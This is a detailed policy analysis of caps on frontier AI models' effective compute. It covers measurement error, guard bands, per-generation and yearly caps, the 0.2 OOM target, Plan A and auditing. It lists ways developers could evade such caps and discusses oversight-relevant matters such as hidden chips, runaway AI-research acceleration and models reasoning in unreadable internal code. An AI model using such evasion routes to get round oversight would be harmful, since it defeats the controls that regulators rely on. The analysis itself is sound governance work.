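| Ho's best guess, same FLOP | 250 | 10 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Capability score, average k | 520 | 14 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Time horizon, slope of 0.454 | 1,200 | 19 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| AI Futures model | 10,000 | 46 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Ho's high rate, same FLOP | 12,000 | 50 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The low rate is hard to believe, since a single fourfold step would then cover most of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Under the other estimates, a fourfold step is worth 3.6 to 6.6 points.

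A regulator that wants each new model to gain at most about 6 points, a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, should set the cap at 10 on the AI Futures estimate and at 4 on Ho's best guess. If it chooses 10 and Ho is right, each model can gain about 10 points. A cap of 4 would allow only 3.6 points per model if the AI Futures estimate is right, so developers would need nearly seven models instead of four to cover the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

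The error does no harm if the regulator uses the same measuring method to set the cap and to enforce it. If one method puts GPT-5 at 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 and another puts it at 250 times, a cap of 10 under the first method allows the same gain as a cap of 4 under the second. Mixing methods could allow larger steps than intended, for example if the regulator took a cap of 10 from the AI Futures model and let an auditor measure steps with a method that gives lower figures.

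All these conversions assume that a tenfold increase in effective compute always adds the same number of points to the index. The index rose by about 10 points a year on average between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but by about 14 a year from September 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, each tenfold increase added more points toward the end of the period. Alternatively, each may have added the same number of points while effective compute grew faster later in the period. The right cap depends on which explanation is correct, and we can't tell from the index alone.

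A small step overall can also hide a large gain in a single skill, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump in programming showed.

### Closed models of 2026

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries and none from 2026. By 2025, Epoch already had little evidence about closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The list gives no compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depends on a series of guesses about how far Anthropic had scaled up from earlier models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch relied on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which only narrows the total to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimate for Grok 3 is better because xAI and Elon Musk had publicly described the hardware and training time.

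Epoch AI doesn't estimate reasoning models' compute from benchmark scores, because their extra thinking raises the scores. It also can't easily add up the compute used in their post-training. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, it assumed that training each of the early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the model it was built on.

Outsiders can still see release dates, prices and benchmark scores. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's post on the model that month scores it at 167 on the index, 17 points above GPT-5. That gap corresponds to a roughly 50-fold step in effective compute if each tenfold increase adds 10.1 points, or roughly 600-fold if it adds 6.1.

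Neither figure shows how much of the step came from extra FLOP, so Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 is still unconfirmed. Epoch's *AI in 2030* found that the training compute of frontier models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. If OpenAI kept to that pace in the 13 months after GPT-5, the rest of the step, a factor of 10 to 120, must have come from better methods and data.

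## Comparing the error in a measured step with the size of a cap

Estimates of the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra range from about a 50-fold to about a 600-fold increase in effective compute. That range would be precise enough to show that the step broke a cap of 30, because even the low end is over the limit. It would not show whether the step broke a cap of 100. The precision a regulator needs therefore depends on the size of the cap and on how close the step is to it.

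### How the errors combine

The step is the ratio of raw FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln(step) = ln(FLOP ratio) + ln(efficiency gain)

The errors in the two terms also add on the logarithmic scale. If they are independent, their squares add, so the larger error accounts for most of the total. Here, a twofold error means an 80% chance that the true value is between half and double the estimate, and a 10% chance that it is more than double.

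The European Commission accepts counts of training compute that are within 30% of the true figure. If 30% is the 80% interval for each of two counts, and the counts err independently, their ratio has a 1.45-fold error. Combining this with a twofold error in the efficiency gain gives a 2.2-fold error in the step. Halving the error in the compute counts would barely reduce the error in the step.

### Six months at the industry's pace

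Ho's best guess for the yearly gain in efficiency was 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. No published source is known to compare that interval with a cap, so the results below are original calculations. They rest on three assumptions:

- The regulator knows the developer's raw FLOP exactly.
- Efficiency grows at a constant rate, and the only doubt is what the rate is.
- The error is log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve.

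The six-month figures are the square roots of the yearly ones. Efficiency grows 3.2 times, with an interval of 1.4 to 7.1. If the developer also uses 1.5 times the FLOP, the step is 4.7 times, with an interval of 2.1 to 10.6. The chance that the step exceeds the cap is 92% for a cap of 2, about 60% for a cap of 4, 12% for a cap of 10 and about 0.2% for a cap of 30. With a cap of 4, a regulator who ruled that the step exceeded the cap would therefore be wrong about 40% of the time.

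A regulator might want to be 90% sure that the true step is under 4. Six months after the last model, the error is 2.24-fold, so the central estimate would have to be about 1.8 or less. But efficiency alone has probably grown 3.2-fold in that time, so to pass, the developer would have to train its new model with 43% less FLOP than it used for the old one.

The next table shows how many months efficiency growth takes to use up the cap, at different levels of certainty, for a developer that adds no FLOP.

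| Cap | Months for which the regulator is 90% sure the step is under the cap | Months until the odds are even | Months until the regulator is 90% sure the step is over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| 10 | 7 | 12 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 18 | 59 |

Under a cap of 4, the regulator can't be confident between the fourth month and the twenty-fourth whether the step exceeds the cap. A larger cap doesn't solve this, because it takes longer to reach and the uncertainty grows in the meantime. Whatever the cap, the regulator can be 90% sure that the step is within it for only 59% of the time it takes to reach even odds of exceeding it. Most developers also add FLOP. If FLOP grows fourfold a year, the 90% assurance lasts about 3 months under a cap of 4 and about 8 months under a cap of 30.

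A regulator who works this way never measures the model. Two developers with the same release dates and the same FLOP get the same step, whatever their researchers achieved, because the rule in effect depends only on time and FLOP.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Using a different estimate of the yearly rate changes the step little. Ho and colleagues also tracked only the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, and found a yearly gain of 9 times, with estimates from 3 to 40. At that rate, the step in the six-month case would be 4.5 times (2.6 to 9.5).

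The interval of 2 to 50 describes the industry's average pace, and individual developers differ from it. If a developer's yearly gain has a twofold error around the average, that developer's interval widens to between 1.7 and 58. Assuming a constant rate also makes the result look more precise than it is. If the rate varied randomly from month to month, the error would grow with the square root of time, and the step after six months would lie between 1.5 and 15.

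A lasting speed-up would be worse, because the regulator would go on using the old rate until someone noticed. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly a doubling in the speed of progress could be detected from benchmark scores. With moderate random variation in the scores, detection took two to three months. Their method also raised frequent false alarms.

The log-normal assumption is weakest in the situation that most worries supporters of a cap, where AI systems take over AI research. With Ho's interval, the assumption makes a 100,000-fold gain in one year practically impossible. Yet in the Epoch AI post, Ho gives roughly a 15% chance of a speed-up that large in that situation. At that pace, a developer would take a fourfold step in about six weeks without using any more FLOP. The table above is therefore unsuitable for a company whose models do most of its research.

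### What a developer can measure for itself

All of this is from an outsider's perspective, and a developer has much better information about its own models. Released models seldom show how an old recipe would have done at a larger scale, but a developer that has kept the smaller test runs of its last recipe can answer much of that question. Ho ends his post by wondering whether some AI researchers already know the answers to problems he lists as open.

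The developer can put the losses of its last model and its new one into the step formula, with the exponent α and the floor E fitted to runs of the old recipe at several sizes. Its last full-size model is a point on the curve, so to measure a fourfold step it has to extend the curve only fourfold beyond that model, whereas academic experiments extend theirs by a factor of thousands or millions. FLOP counts matter only for fitting the exponent, and an error of the same proportion in every run doesn't change it.

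Three errors go into the result. The table assumes a true exponent of 0.093 and a last model with a reducible loss of 0.50, and uses plausible sizes for the errors:

- The exponent is uncertain by 10%, which is roughly how far apart the academic fits with the same tokenizer are.
- The floor is uncertain by 0.03. That is the difference between the value of 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues chose for a public collection of web text called C4 and an earlier team's 1.87 for the same collection.
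- The measured loss is uncertain by 0.004. Gundlach and colleagues tested their models on 500,000 tokens. If the loss on a single token typically strays from the average by about 3, the average over that many tokens is uncertain by about 0.004.

| True step | Error from the exponent | Error from the floor | Error from the measured loss | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
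| 4 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| 30 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.54 |

A developer could therefore estimate a fourfold step as between about 3.3 and 4.8 times. The outside estimate, for models six months apart, gives 1.8 to 8.9 times. The error in the measured loss is the easiest to reduce, since a hundred times as much test text would cut it tenfold. The error from the exponent grows with the size of the step, because the developer has to extend the curve further.

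The accuracy of Marin's Delphi forecast suggests that real developers could do this well. But Marin used one fixed recipe on one dataset, and no leading developer has published a comparable test.

### Errors that remain inside the company

The statistical error in a fitted exponent is usually tiny. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty in their extrapolations to come from the tuning of the training settings, the choice of floor and the dataset. Tuning is the hardest of these to check. Researchers long believed that the SGD optimizer was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study got SGD close to Adam's results with the right settings. If a developer tunes its small runs more carefully than its large ones, the curve looks too flat and the fitted exponent is too low. With an exponent 10% too low, a true step of 4 would be measured as 4.7.

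The developer also can't measure the step before training the model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A forecast from small tests of the new recipe could therefore be wrong by much more than the figures in the table, and the developer learns the real loss only after paying for the training run.

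The choice of reference curve matters less when a developer compares a new Transformer with its last one, because older and modern Transformers have similar exponents. A step of 4 on the modern curve is 4.3 on the older one, and a step of 10 is 11. But if the new model's design differs from the Transformer as much as the Transformer differed from the LSTM, the choice of curve could matter more than all the errors in the table combined.

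Post-training is the largest gap, because loss on ordinary text barely reflects it. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of Tülu 405B, an open model made by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B more post-training. One stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the original model, and raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. The study calls that gain marginal and would let the developer leave the stage out of its detailed count, since the stage falls below a 20% threshold of significance. But it warns that techniques like this, which use little compute, can greatly improve specific abilities, and it would let the authorities insist on counting them.

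If the developer also estimates its gain from post-training, with a twofold error, the total error for a fourfold step rises from a factor of 1.21 to 2.05, close to the outsider's 2.24 after six months. The developer's measurement is much more accurate than the outsider's only for the part of the step that comes from pretraining. A developer whose post-training has barely changed between the two models can largely ignore the added error, because only the change in post-training adds to the step.

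### Published tolerances

Work on compute thresholds contains little about measurement error. The EU's 30% margin is the clearest figure. The records developers must keep of their estimates would also help with a cap, because an inspector could use them to check whether the developer counted compute the same way for both models.

*AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official registers of AI models, recommends that the reported number of parameters be accurate to within 10%. The FLOP formula multiplies by this number, so a 10% error in parameters produces a 10% error in FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to measure FLOP for different types of system.

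According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the existing thresholds all rely on self-reported figures from developers. None of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to check that the reported compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run, so nobody has tested the 30% margin against an outside measurement. No known published work sets a tolerance for the efficiency multiplier, which has the larger error.

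### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

Regulators of physical goods routinely deal with measurement error. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology (the law on weights, meters and other measuring instruments), distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. One of its examples of a tolerance limit is a maximum of 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre of waste water. The gap between the two limits is the guard band, and the side of the tolerance limit on which the regulator puts it determines who bears the risk from measurement error.

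Suppose the cap is 4 and the estimate has the 2.24-fold error of the six-month case. If the developer bears the uncertainty, a model passes only if its estimated step is below 1.8. If the regulator bears it, the limit rises to 8.9, because the regulator is 90% sure that the true step exceeds 4 only when the estimate is above that. With no guard band, the limit is 4. The model with an estimated step of 4.7 passes only if the regulator bears the uncertainty.

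With the limit at 8.9, a model with an estimated step just below that could pass despite a 10% chance that its true step was over 20. With the limit at 1.8, the regulator would stop many models that are really within the cap. Requiring 99% assurance would lower the limit to 0.93. The developer could then not release even an exact copy of its last model, which has a step of 1, if the regulator still assumed a 2.24-fold error.

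The assumed shape of the error also affects which measurements pass. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* gives an example from chemical testing, with a legal limit of 2 nanograms per gram and a rule that a laboratory must be 95% sure before it rejects a sample. The laboratory accepts anything up to 3.6 if it assumes a log-normal error, but only up to about 3.2 if it assumes a normal one, so a sample measured at 3.3 passes only under the log-normal assumption. A regulator should therefore fix the shape in advance, or a developer will argue for whichever one lets its model through.

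OIML leaves the choice of limits to policy, because it depends on what each mistake costs. For a simple pass-or-stop decision, the rule that minimises the expected cost is to stop the model when

chance that the step is over the cap > S / (S + P)

where S is the cost of wrongly stopping a model and P is the cost of wrongly passing one. If the two mistakes cost the same, the regulator should stop any model that is more likely than not to be over the cap. A demand for 90% assurance implies that a wrong pass is nine times as costly as a wrong stop. In the six-month case, with its 60% chance of being over, the regulator should pass the model only if a wrong stop costs at least one and a half times as much as a wrong pass.

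A wrong stop delays a useful product and wastes a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could also give the lead to a rival or another country. A wrong pass puts into use a model that is too capable for its tests and safeguards. The harm from a wrong pass depends on the size of the overshoot, since a step of 4.5 is hardly more dangerous than a step of 4, but a step of 20 might be. The formula treats every overshoot as equally bad, which is too crude near the cap. It is more useful for estimates with a long upper tail.

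*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not directly decide high-stakes questions, because training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk. A cap that forbids a model would do that. The objection is weaker if exceeding the cap leads to more testing or an outside review. A wrong stop then causes a delay of a few weeks, S is small, and the regulator can reasonably put the guard band on the developer's side.

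A regulator can also avoid much of the choice by measuring twice. An international standard on conformity testing, which iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods* summarises, describes a two-stage procedure that uses a second measurement to reduce wrong decisions. For a cap on the step, the first stage could use only FLOP and release dates. In the six-month case, these would be enough to pass the model under a cap of 30 and stop it under a cap of 2. Under a cap of 4, the developer would have to share its loss curves for the second stage, and with an error of about 1.2 most cases would then be clear.

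A guard band works only for errors of known size in a quantity that everyone defines the same way. The OIML guide applies to properties with essentially one true value, and it assumes that whoever measures them has already corrected for known systematic errors. Effective compute doesn't have essentially one true value until a rule fixes the reference method, the test text and the treatment of post-training. Two engineers who use different reference curves can get different steps for the same two models even with no measurement error, and a guard band can't show which of them is right.

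### How precise the measurement must be for each cap

If uncertainty counts against the developer, the error lowers the largest measured step that passes. A reasonable minimum is that the developer can still use half of the cap, counted in orders of magnitude. With a cap of 4, a model with a measured step of 2 should pass. The largest acceptable error is then the square root of the cap. The table compares this limit with the error from a developer's own loss curves and shows how much room is left for the error in estimating gains from post-training.

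| Cap | Largest acceptable error | Error from the developer's own loss curves | Largest acceptable error for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.13 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.21 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.35 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 1.54 | 5.2 |

An outside estimate made six months after the last model has an error factor of 2.24, which is too large for caps of 2 and 4 but acceptable for caps of 10 and 30. After a year the error factor is 5, which is barely acceptable for the cap of 30 and too large for the others. Even with the cap of 30, the developer would gain little, because the regulator would allow an estimated step of at most 6, and the industry's pace alone would already have raised the estimate to 10.

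Loss curves alone are precise enough for all four caps, even if the exponent is uncertain by 25%, which adds only a 1.4-fold error to a fourfold step. The gain from reasoning training, in the last column, is much less certain. Published estimates range from 1 to 100 times around a central value of 10, a tenfold error that is too large for every cap in the table. A developer with its own controlled tests could do much better on any single benchmark, but it would still have to combine the benchmarks. In the earlier example, a different weighting of mathematics and writing changed the multiplier from 10 to 32, a factor of 3.2, which is slightly too large even for a cap of 10. A rule could remove that disagreement by fixing the weights in advance, but developers would then know exactly which tests to avoid improving on.

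A cap of 2 is therefore realistic only between models with nearly the same post-training. A cap of 4 requires knowing the gain from post-training to within a factor of about 2, which may be possible for a cooperative developer that tests both of its recipes side by side. Caps of 10 and 30 can be enforced with much rougher figures, but they also allow much larger steps. On Ho's best guess, a cap of 30 allows about a year and a half of progress in methods and data with no extra FLOP.

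## Caps per model generation and caps per year

How much progress a cap allows depends on its size and how often it applies. A rule can limit the step from each model to the next, or how much a developer's effective compute grows in a year.

### Splitting a step

Under a 4-fold cap per generation, a developer that releases one model a year can increase effective compute 4-fold a year. With two releases a year, it can increase it 16-fold. According to dates reported by the ARC Prize Foundation and Reuters, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. A developer that kept up that pace could increase effective compute about 4,600-fold in a year (4 to the power 365/60) without exceeding the cap.

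No developer is known to be growing that fast. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster who signs as Eli estimates that effective compute grows about 28 times a year without a cap, the product of about 4.5 times from compute and 6.3 times from software. At that pace, a model released 60 days after the previous one would have on average only 1.7 times its effective compute, and a cap of 4 times per step would not constrain a developer that releases a model at least every five months.

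Under a 4-fold cap per generation, a developer could take a 64-fold step in three models, at 4, 16 and 64 times the old model's effective compute. If the whole step came from extra FLOP and the developer trained each model from scratch, the three runs would together use 84 times the old model's compute instead of 64 times, or 31% more. The developer could avoid the extra compute by training one model, saving copies along the way and calling each copy a generation. The cap would then only require the developer to stop three times, much like the 4-fold test trigger that Anthropic once used.

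The definition of a generation therefore decides what the cap does, and each obvious definition has a gap.

| What starts a new generation | How a developer could get round the cap |
|---|---|
| A new model name | Choose names to suit the rule |
| A new pretraining run | Keep post-training the old model |
| A public release | Use the stronger models only inside the company |
| Any saved copy above the last one | Declare as many copies as it needs |

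The second gap is already large, because reasoning training gave a roughly tenfold gain without new pretraining. The third gap matters most to people who worry about AI systems doing AI research, since a company can use an unreleased model for that research.

A waiting time works better than any of these definitions. A rule could compare each new model with the best model that the developer has had in regular use for at least six months. With a cap of 4, growth could be at most 16-fold a year, however many models the developer trained, so the rule would already be a limit on growth over time. People would also have six months to find a model's problems before the next full step, which was the reason for wanting small steps.

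### Saving up

A yearly cap removes the reason to split a large step across several models. A developer allowed to grow 10-fold a year can reach the same effective compute by the end of the year with one model or with six. But unused growth carries over, so after two years without a new model, the developer may take a 100-fold step at once. Ho's best guess put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 250-fold, and a 100-fold step covers more than four fifths of that distance on a logarithmic scale.

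If a 10-fold yearly cap applies to each calendar year, a developer can take one 10-fold step on 31 December and another on 1 January. A rolling cap prevents this by limiting each new model to 10 times the effective compute of the best model the developer had twelve months earlier. It also stops developers from saving up unused allowance, because a developer that has waited two years still gets only a 10-fold step.

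The next table combines a cap of 4 per generation with a yearly cap of 10 that lets developers save.

| Time since the last model | 4 per generation | 10 per year | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 years | 4 | 100 | 4 |

The yearly cap is the tighter one for about the first seven months, and the cap per generation is tighter after that. Together they limit the size of any single step, but a developer that waits can still build up unused allowance and then use it. After two years, it could release models with 4, 16, 64 and 100 times the effective compute of its old model within a few weeks. With a rolling yearly limit, it could release one at 4 times and one at 10 times, and would then have to wait a year.

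All these rules compare a developer with its own past, so a company far behind the leader may never catch up legally. The alternative is one ceiling for all developers that rises over time. A follower may then take a step of any size under the ceiling. Its staff will have no experience with models that strong, although the world will have some.

### The 0.2 OOM target

The most detailed proposal for such a ceiling is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* from 2023. Its author took the growth rate from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and the idea from the 2°C climate target, a single number that people can support for different reasons and through different policies. Everyone in the world should keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. No model may reach this limit:

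log₁₀(FLOP) < 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The 24 stands for 10²⁴ FLOP, the author's estimate of the largest run in 2022. The limit rises by 58% a year, or 100-fold a decade, and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027, 10²⁶ in 2032 and about 4 × 10²⁹ in 2050. The author notes that training runs grew at about this rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom. In 2023 they were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so the target would spread ten years of growth at that rate over twenty-five years. The author thinks the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT, and would gain little from faster growth.

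The statement of the target leaves open how to measure a training run. The author suggests an "effective training footprint", which counts FLOP by these rules:

- A model starts at zero, and its footprint includes all the FLOP its developer uses to train it from then on.
- A model built on an earlier one inherits the earlier one's footprint.
- A system made of several models has the sum of their footprints.
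- If a major new algorithm cuts the FLOP needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it rises by the same factor.

The last rule makes the footprint a form of effective compute. The rule is too loose for a law, because it doesn't define what counts as major, and many small improvements could add up to a large one. Multiplying together separate factors for each innovation can also overstate the total, as it did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

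The next table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates of raw FLOP for two models.

| Model | Released | Raw training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the limit at release | First allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 12 | August 2028 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 110 | April 2035 |

The author used a higher estimate for GPT-4, 2.8 × 10²⁵, and got 29 March 2029. All these dates leave out the rule about better algorithms. If training efficiency has improved 2.8-fold a year since the start of 2022, Grok 3's footprint is about 25 times its raw FLOP, and the formula doesn't allow it until 2042. At Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, the date is the end of 2050, when the proposal ends.

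Efficiency alone grows much faster than the limit. To keep the footprint within 58% growth, a developer would have to cut its FLOP by 43% a year if efficiency grows 2.8-fold, and by 84% if it grows 10-fold. Applying the definition in full would therefore force training runs to shrink every year, although the author presents the target as a slower version of the existing trend.

### Objections to the target

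The author set the starting point at 1 January 2022 so that nobody could get a higher cap by delaying the talks. One commenter replied that the cap should start at the leaders' current level, because otherwise everyone who agrees to it without having built a GPT-4 accepts second-class status until 2029. The author pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let some countries keep the weapons they had. The commenter answered that those countries could threaten anyone who broke the rules, whereas GPT-4 gives OpenAI no such power. The author replied that a target is not a policy, and that the 2°C warming target helped people coordinate despite the same problem. But people are even less likely to accept a 2022 starting point now that a model has exceeded the cap by a factor of 110.

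Another commenter objected that the limit should rise slightly faster than chips improve, or else the amount of idle computing power will never shrink. The author argues that the target already meets this condition. The limit doubles every 18 months, while under Moore's law transistor counts double about every two years. More recent data show a smaller margin. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, against 58% for the limit. For a developer with a constant budget, the gap between what it could afford to train and what it would be allowed to train would narrow by about 6% a year. A gap the size of Grok 3's would take roughly 75 years to close, and longer if budgets grew.

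The commenter preferred a middle course that slows growth but gradually uses up the idle hardware. Another commenter thought the worry was overstated, because stopping cheaters from using idle chips may be easier than solving alignment in a hurry.

A third suggestion was to limit the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of benchmarks, which would account for gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as from extra FLOP. The author liked the comparison with the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, and proposed limiting training compute directly while adjusting the limit according to the basket. A regulator could do this without calculating an efficiency multiplier. If scores rose faster than planned one year, it would lower the FLOP limit for the next, so errors would be corrected a year late but would not accumulate.

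The commenter who proposed the basket later pointed out a weakness in it, that developers would move into areas no benchmark covers. The suggested fix is to test the large general models on each new area first, then let scores there rise from that starting level at the same rate as the rest of the basket. Percentage gains can also understate progress near the top of a test. A rise from 90% to 99% improves the score by 10% but cuts the number of mistakes by 90%.

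### How errors accumulate

A regulator that measures each model against the last has to multiply the steps together to find a developer's total increase in effective compute. If each true step were 25% larger than the measured one, six steps measured at 4-fold each would appear to total a 4,096-fold increase. The real increase would be about 15,600-fold, which is 3.8 times as large (1.25⁶). Random errors of the same typical size would partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 1.7-fold.

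A developer's engineers could underestimate the gain from a new recipe if they rerun the old one at a larger scale for comparison. They may tune the old recipe better than they could when it was new, which makes it look stronger and the gain look smaller. If this error recurs at about the same size in each comparison, the total error grows faster when releases are more frequent. At one model every 60 days, six steps take about a year.

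Measuring every model against one frozen reference keeps measurement errors from compounding. The engineers make the reference runs once, so the sixth model's reading is still off by only 25%. However, the reference curve has to extend 4,096-fold instead of 4-fold. If the curve's exponent is uncertain by 10%, the resulting error grows from 1.15-fold for one step to 2.3-fold for six. The reference also becomes less useful as models move away from its design and the old benchmarks become too easy.

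Some errors build up equally under both methods. If the regulator uses the same loss curve every time, the losses of the models in between cancel when the steps are multiplied:

((L1 − E) / (L2 − E)) × ((L2 − E) / (L3 − E)) = (L1 − E) / (L3 − E)

The chain of steps then gives the same result as the direct comparison, and a wrong exponent distorts both by the same amount. A frozen reference also doesn't help with gains that the test doesn't measure. If pretraining loss misses a 25% improvement from post-training in every generation, the missing gains compound to 3.8-fold over six generations, whichever model serves as the reference.

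A regulator could measure each model against the last and also check every third one directly against an older reference. After three 4-fold steps, a 25% error in the same direction at each step would have compounded to about 2-fold. Uncertainty in the exponent would give the direct check an error of about 1.5-fold, so it would only just detect the drift.

When a ceiling rises over time, an error in measuring effective compute changes how early a model can be released. If the ceiling rises 10-fold a year and a regulator measures a model at half its true effective compute, the developer can release it about three and a half months too early. Under the target of 0.2 OOM a year, the same error allows release a year and a half too early. Measurement therefore needs to be more accurate when the ceiling rises more slowly.

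### Plan A and the stockpiling objection

A cap works only as long as people obey it, and whatever developers don't use in the meantime remains available. The dispute over this has centred on Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) from 2030 to 2040.

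Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which two governments put nearly all AI chips in data centres that the other side can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together until they pause in the mid-2030s, at the level of top human geniuses. Plan A doesn't define the ceiling in effective compute, but it steers developers to get most of their improvement from more training compute and slows the search for better algorithms.

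Inspectors can find chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it leaks. The plan assumes that each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and a leaked algorithm would make those hidden chips more dangerous. Extra compute also lets developers build large models that reason in readable text, which are easier to supervise than small models that reason in an internal code. Companies must publish their research, so they have less reason to race for secret methods, and the governments can ban methods they consider dangerous.

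Compute limits also work well with tradable permits. Rodriguez and Cox describe how countries in Plan A hold economic growth to one doubling a year with a cap-and-trade system for compute. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a defence of the plan, concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the plan builds up compute that would speed up the race it is meant to prevent. Under the plan, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about 5 times faster. Davidson therefore calculates that the acceleration would be 25 times faster (5²) if the plan broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster (5⁴) if it broke down in 2040. An acceleration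 that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

The published but forbidden algorithms add to the store, because a country or company that left the deal could use all of them at once. As chips and methods spread, more groups could do this, and each might be tempted to move first for fear that another will. Davidson thinks this danger matters little if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster anyway. But Plan A could make things much worse if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a runaway acceleration and the risk of extinction was only 10%.

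The plan's answer is to make the build-up reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal breaks down, the two sides destroy the compute built since it was made. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular permission messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada on the same terms. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists this threat of destruction among the plan's answers to Davidson.

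Davidson doubts that this kind of deterrence would hold. The other side would have to detect cheating and destroy the chips almost at once, because a delay of even a few days could let the cheat finish the acceleration or copy its models elsewhere. It would also have to be willing to lose its own data centres in return. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking first, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. To keep the cheat from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the economy.

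He leans towards the opposite plan, which freezes the chip supply and lets algorithms improve slowly, though he isn't sure which is safer. His main argument is that a government can add chips later if needed but would find it very hard to destroy ones it already has. A reader of the post on Forethought's newsletter objected that software progress is less predictable, because someone might find a far more efficient way to learn, and that governments would struggle to agree on which research to allow.

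*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* goes further and proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. One commenter on *AI 2040* estimated that rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, and doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of 2. The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. It worried, however, that a secret project with 100,000 chips might have a large advantage in a world without chips, whereas it would have little in a world full of them.

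A cap on effective compute falls between these plans because it limits the product of FLOP and efficiency and lets the developer choose the mix. Better algorithms are often cheaper than more FLOP, so developers might use up the allowance on algorithms and use their growing stock of chips to serve customers. Those chips would still be available for a race.

If developers could grow effective compute 28-fold a year, as the growth estimates suggest, but a cap held them to 10-fold, the gap between what they could train and what the cap allows would widen by a factor of 2.8 a year. After three years the gap would be about 22-fold, and a developer could close much of it in one step if the cap lapsed. This figure is probably too high, because developers discover some methods only by training at large scale, and the cap would delay those discoveries too. A rolling limit cancels a developer's unused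 allowance, but the developer keeps its chips and research.

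## Whether an outside auditor could measure and enforce the cap

A developer close to the limit has reason to prefer a low estimate of its step, so someone outside the company needs to check the figure. Raw training compute is well suited to outside checks. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* lists six features that make it useful to regulators. Five of them weaken when a regulator multiplies compute by an efficiency factor.

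### Which merits of raw compute survive

| Feature | Raw training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | roughly, through loss and then ability | better, because it also counts better methods |
| Easy to measure | from the model's design or hardware records | needs a reference method, test text and a fitted curve |
| Hard to evade | less compute gives a weaker model | a developer can lower the estimate and keep the ability |
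| Known before training | from the planned size and amount of text | only as a forecast |
| Checkable from outside | a cloud company can count chip use without seeing the design | an auditor needs internal results |
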